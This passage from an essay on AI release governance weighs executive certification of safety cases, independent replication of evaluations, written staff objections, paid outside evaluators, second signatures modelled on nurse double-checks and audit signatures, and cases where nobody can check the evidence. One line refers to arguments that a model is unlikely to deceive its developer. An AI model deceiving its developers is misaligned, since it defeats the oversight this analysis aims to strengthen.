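Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks, playing safety experts and decision-makers at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case themselves. The wider exercise also led them to change the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. These results are encouraging, but the people who developed the method also assessed it. They designed the tests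 for decision-makers but didn't try them on anybody, so it isn't known whether a busy chief executive would pass or whether passing would improve her decisions.

### Help from people who did not write the file

Other proposals would give the signer information that the authors of the file might have missed or left out.

Disclosing which findings AI produced is easy and would help the signer decide where to direct her questions. But if AI contributed to nearly every page, the disclosure would be of little use to her. It would be more useful to report how many results a person re-examined and how often that person disagreed.

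An independent team could also repeat some of the tests, perhaps with another developer's model as the judge. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what outsiders would need to evaluate five types of safety claim, and what developers typically fail to disclose. One type is the claim that a company's evaluations were sufficient to support a release. Replication takes time, and developers have good reason to keep tests about weapons confidential, although they could share them privately. Another developer's model may catch mistakes common to the original judge's model family, but a team that reuses the same scenarios will miss anything they leave out. If the team also wrote some of its own scenarios, the replication would take more work but probably find more problems.

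Staff who disagree with the file should be able to record their objections. Barrett and colleagues include a prompt to check whether a safety case represents dissenting experts' views or glosses over them. Like the employee reports in SB 1047, a written objection would make it hard for the signer to claim that nobody told her. For the same reason, managers may discourage staff from writing objections down. Other staff may object to everything to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to notice. A company could reduce both problems by requiring several named safety employees to each send the signer their most serious objection and state what evidence would resolve it.

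Outside evaluators are less exposed to pressure from the company. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's board oversees the outside auditor's reports, according to the National Law Review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic under which registered evaluators would report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the developer could pay the evaluators if the payment did not affect their independence.

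Both arrangements send the evaluators' findings to someone other than the executive approving the release. A certification could require the executive to speak to the evaluators without the people who wrote the file present, and to record what the evaluators would have tested with more time. The conversation would take an hour or two. Its value would depend on the evaluators being frank, which is harder if they hope the company will hire them again.

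### A second signature

A law could require a second signature from someone with the power to stop the release, such as the head of safety. Hospitals have long used a similar safeguard, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

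A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found that a rule requiring two signatures had produced checks that were "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had been right on Wednesday.

An older study, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, was more positive. It found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, though the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. A similar reduction of almost 30 per cent in catastrophic AI releases would be well worth a second signature, but nobody knows whether a second signature would achieve it. The same article raises the concern that double-checking spreads responsibility, so that each person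 may rely on the other.

The second signer should therefore see the test results and write down an opinion before learning what the chief executive thinks. She also needs protection from dismissal, perhaps through a rule that the board must consent to it, because she may not use her power to stop the launch if she could be fired for doing so.

A ban on indemnity would preserve the signer's incentive to check, but it would not specify what she should check and might deter cautious candidates. A sensible compromise is to ban cover for fines, as the FCA does, but let companies and insurers pay for an honest executive's legal defence.

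### Should the auditor sign instead?

A lead auditor's job includes testing evidence, but the evidence that signing makes auditors more careful is weaker than the British study of audit partners suggested. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands required partners to sign. The American study, *What's in a Name?*, found no significant effect on eight of its nine measures of audit quality.

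Canada is a useful comparison because its rules varied between groups of companies and over time. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, tested three ways of identifying the audit partner, including printing her name in the audit report. Only three of their 32 main results showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results at a 5 per cent threshold. The rules mostly changed who could identify the partner, so their effects don't show what a ban or a large fine would do.

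Who pays the auditor may matter more than how the certification is written. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

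Duflo and colleagues then tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants, 233 of which came under the new rules. According to the research organisation 3ie, auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of reports, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers found that the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants reduced their pollution.

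The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The rechecks worked because an agency could measure the pollution again. Regulators could also recheck an auditor's scores for test conversations, but not her opinion that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Some auditor signatures would certify very little. The bill *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would have each auditor certify that the audit "was completed", though it would also prohibit auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

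Certification works better if the auditor and the executive both sign, but for different things. Audits of organisations that spend US federal grants already work this way. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Certification must be completed by two separate individuals* requires one certification from the audit firm and another from the audited organisation, and nobody can sign for both. The auditor of an AI company could certify her findings and how she reached them. The executive could certify that she received those findings unedited, list the checks she directed, and give her reasons for the release. If a legislature wants only one signature, an auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays is more likely than the executive to find a flaw, but an auditor who depends on the developer for work is a poor substitute for an executive who can stop the launch.

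### When nobody can check

All these designs assume that an executive can check something relevant. Past some level of complexity she may not be able to, and her signature would then become a formality. Barrett and colleagues leave this problem partly open. They describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers, and ask how she could show that her trust was justified. If the engineers in turn defer to an AI system, there may be nobody in the chain who understands the evidence.

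Even when an executive signs without engaging with the evidence, the signature establishes who had the authority to stop the release and deters her from hiding a failed test that she knows about. But a British-style responsibilities map can establish authority without a certificate, and deterring lies does not prevent honest mistakes. Such a signature can also do harm if other people rely on it, as TSB's directors relied on Carlos Abarca's assurance about the supplier.

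The objection is overstated when someone can sample the evidence. An executive can order a random check of an AI judge without knowing how the judge works, as with voting machines. The objection is much stronger against a long argument that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, because there are no marked answers to sample.

According to a definition that Feakins and colleagues quote, a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". If nobody at the company can follow the argument, the safety case does not meet that definition, however many people sign it. The certification should therefore require the executive to identify any parts that she and her staff could not follow. Barrett and colleagues would accept such a gap if her decision did not depend on it. If it did, they would expect her to close the gap, justify relying on somebody else, or treat the gap as a reason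 not to decide. A law could add that "somebody else" must be a person, but this would stop some releases that an AI adviser had correctly judged to be safe.
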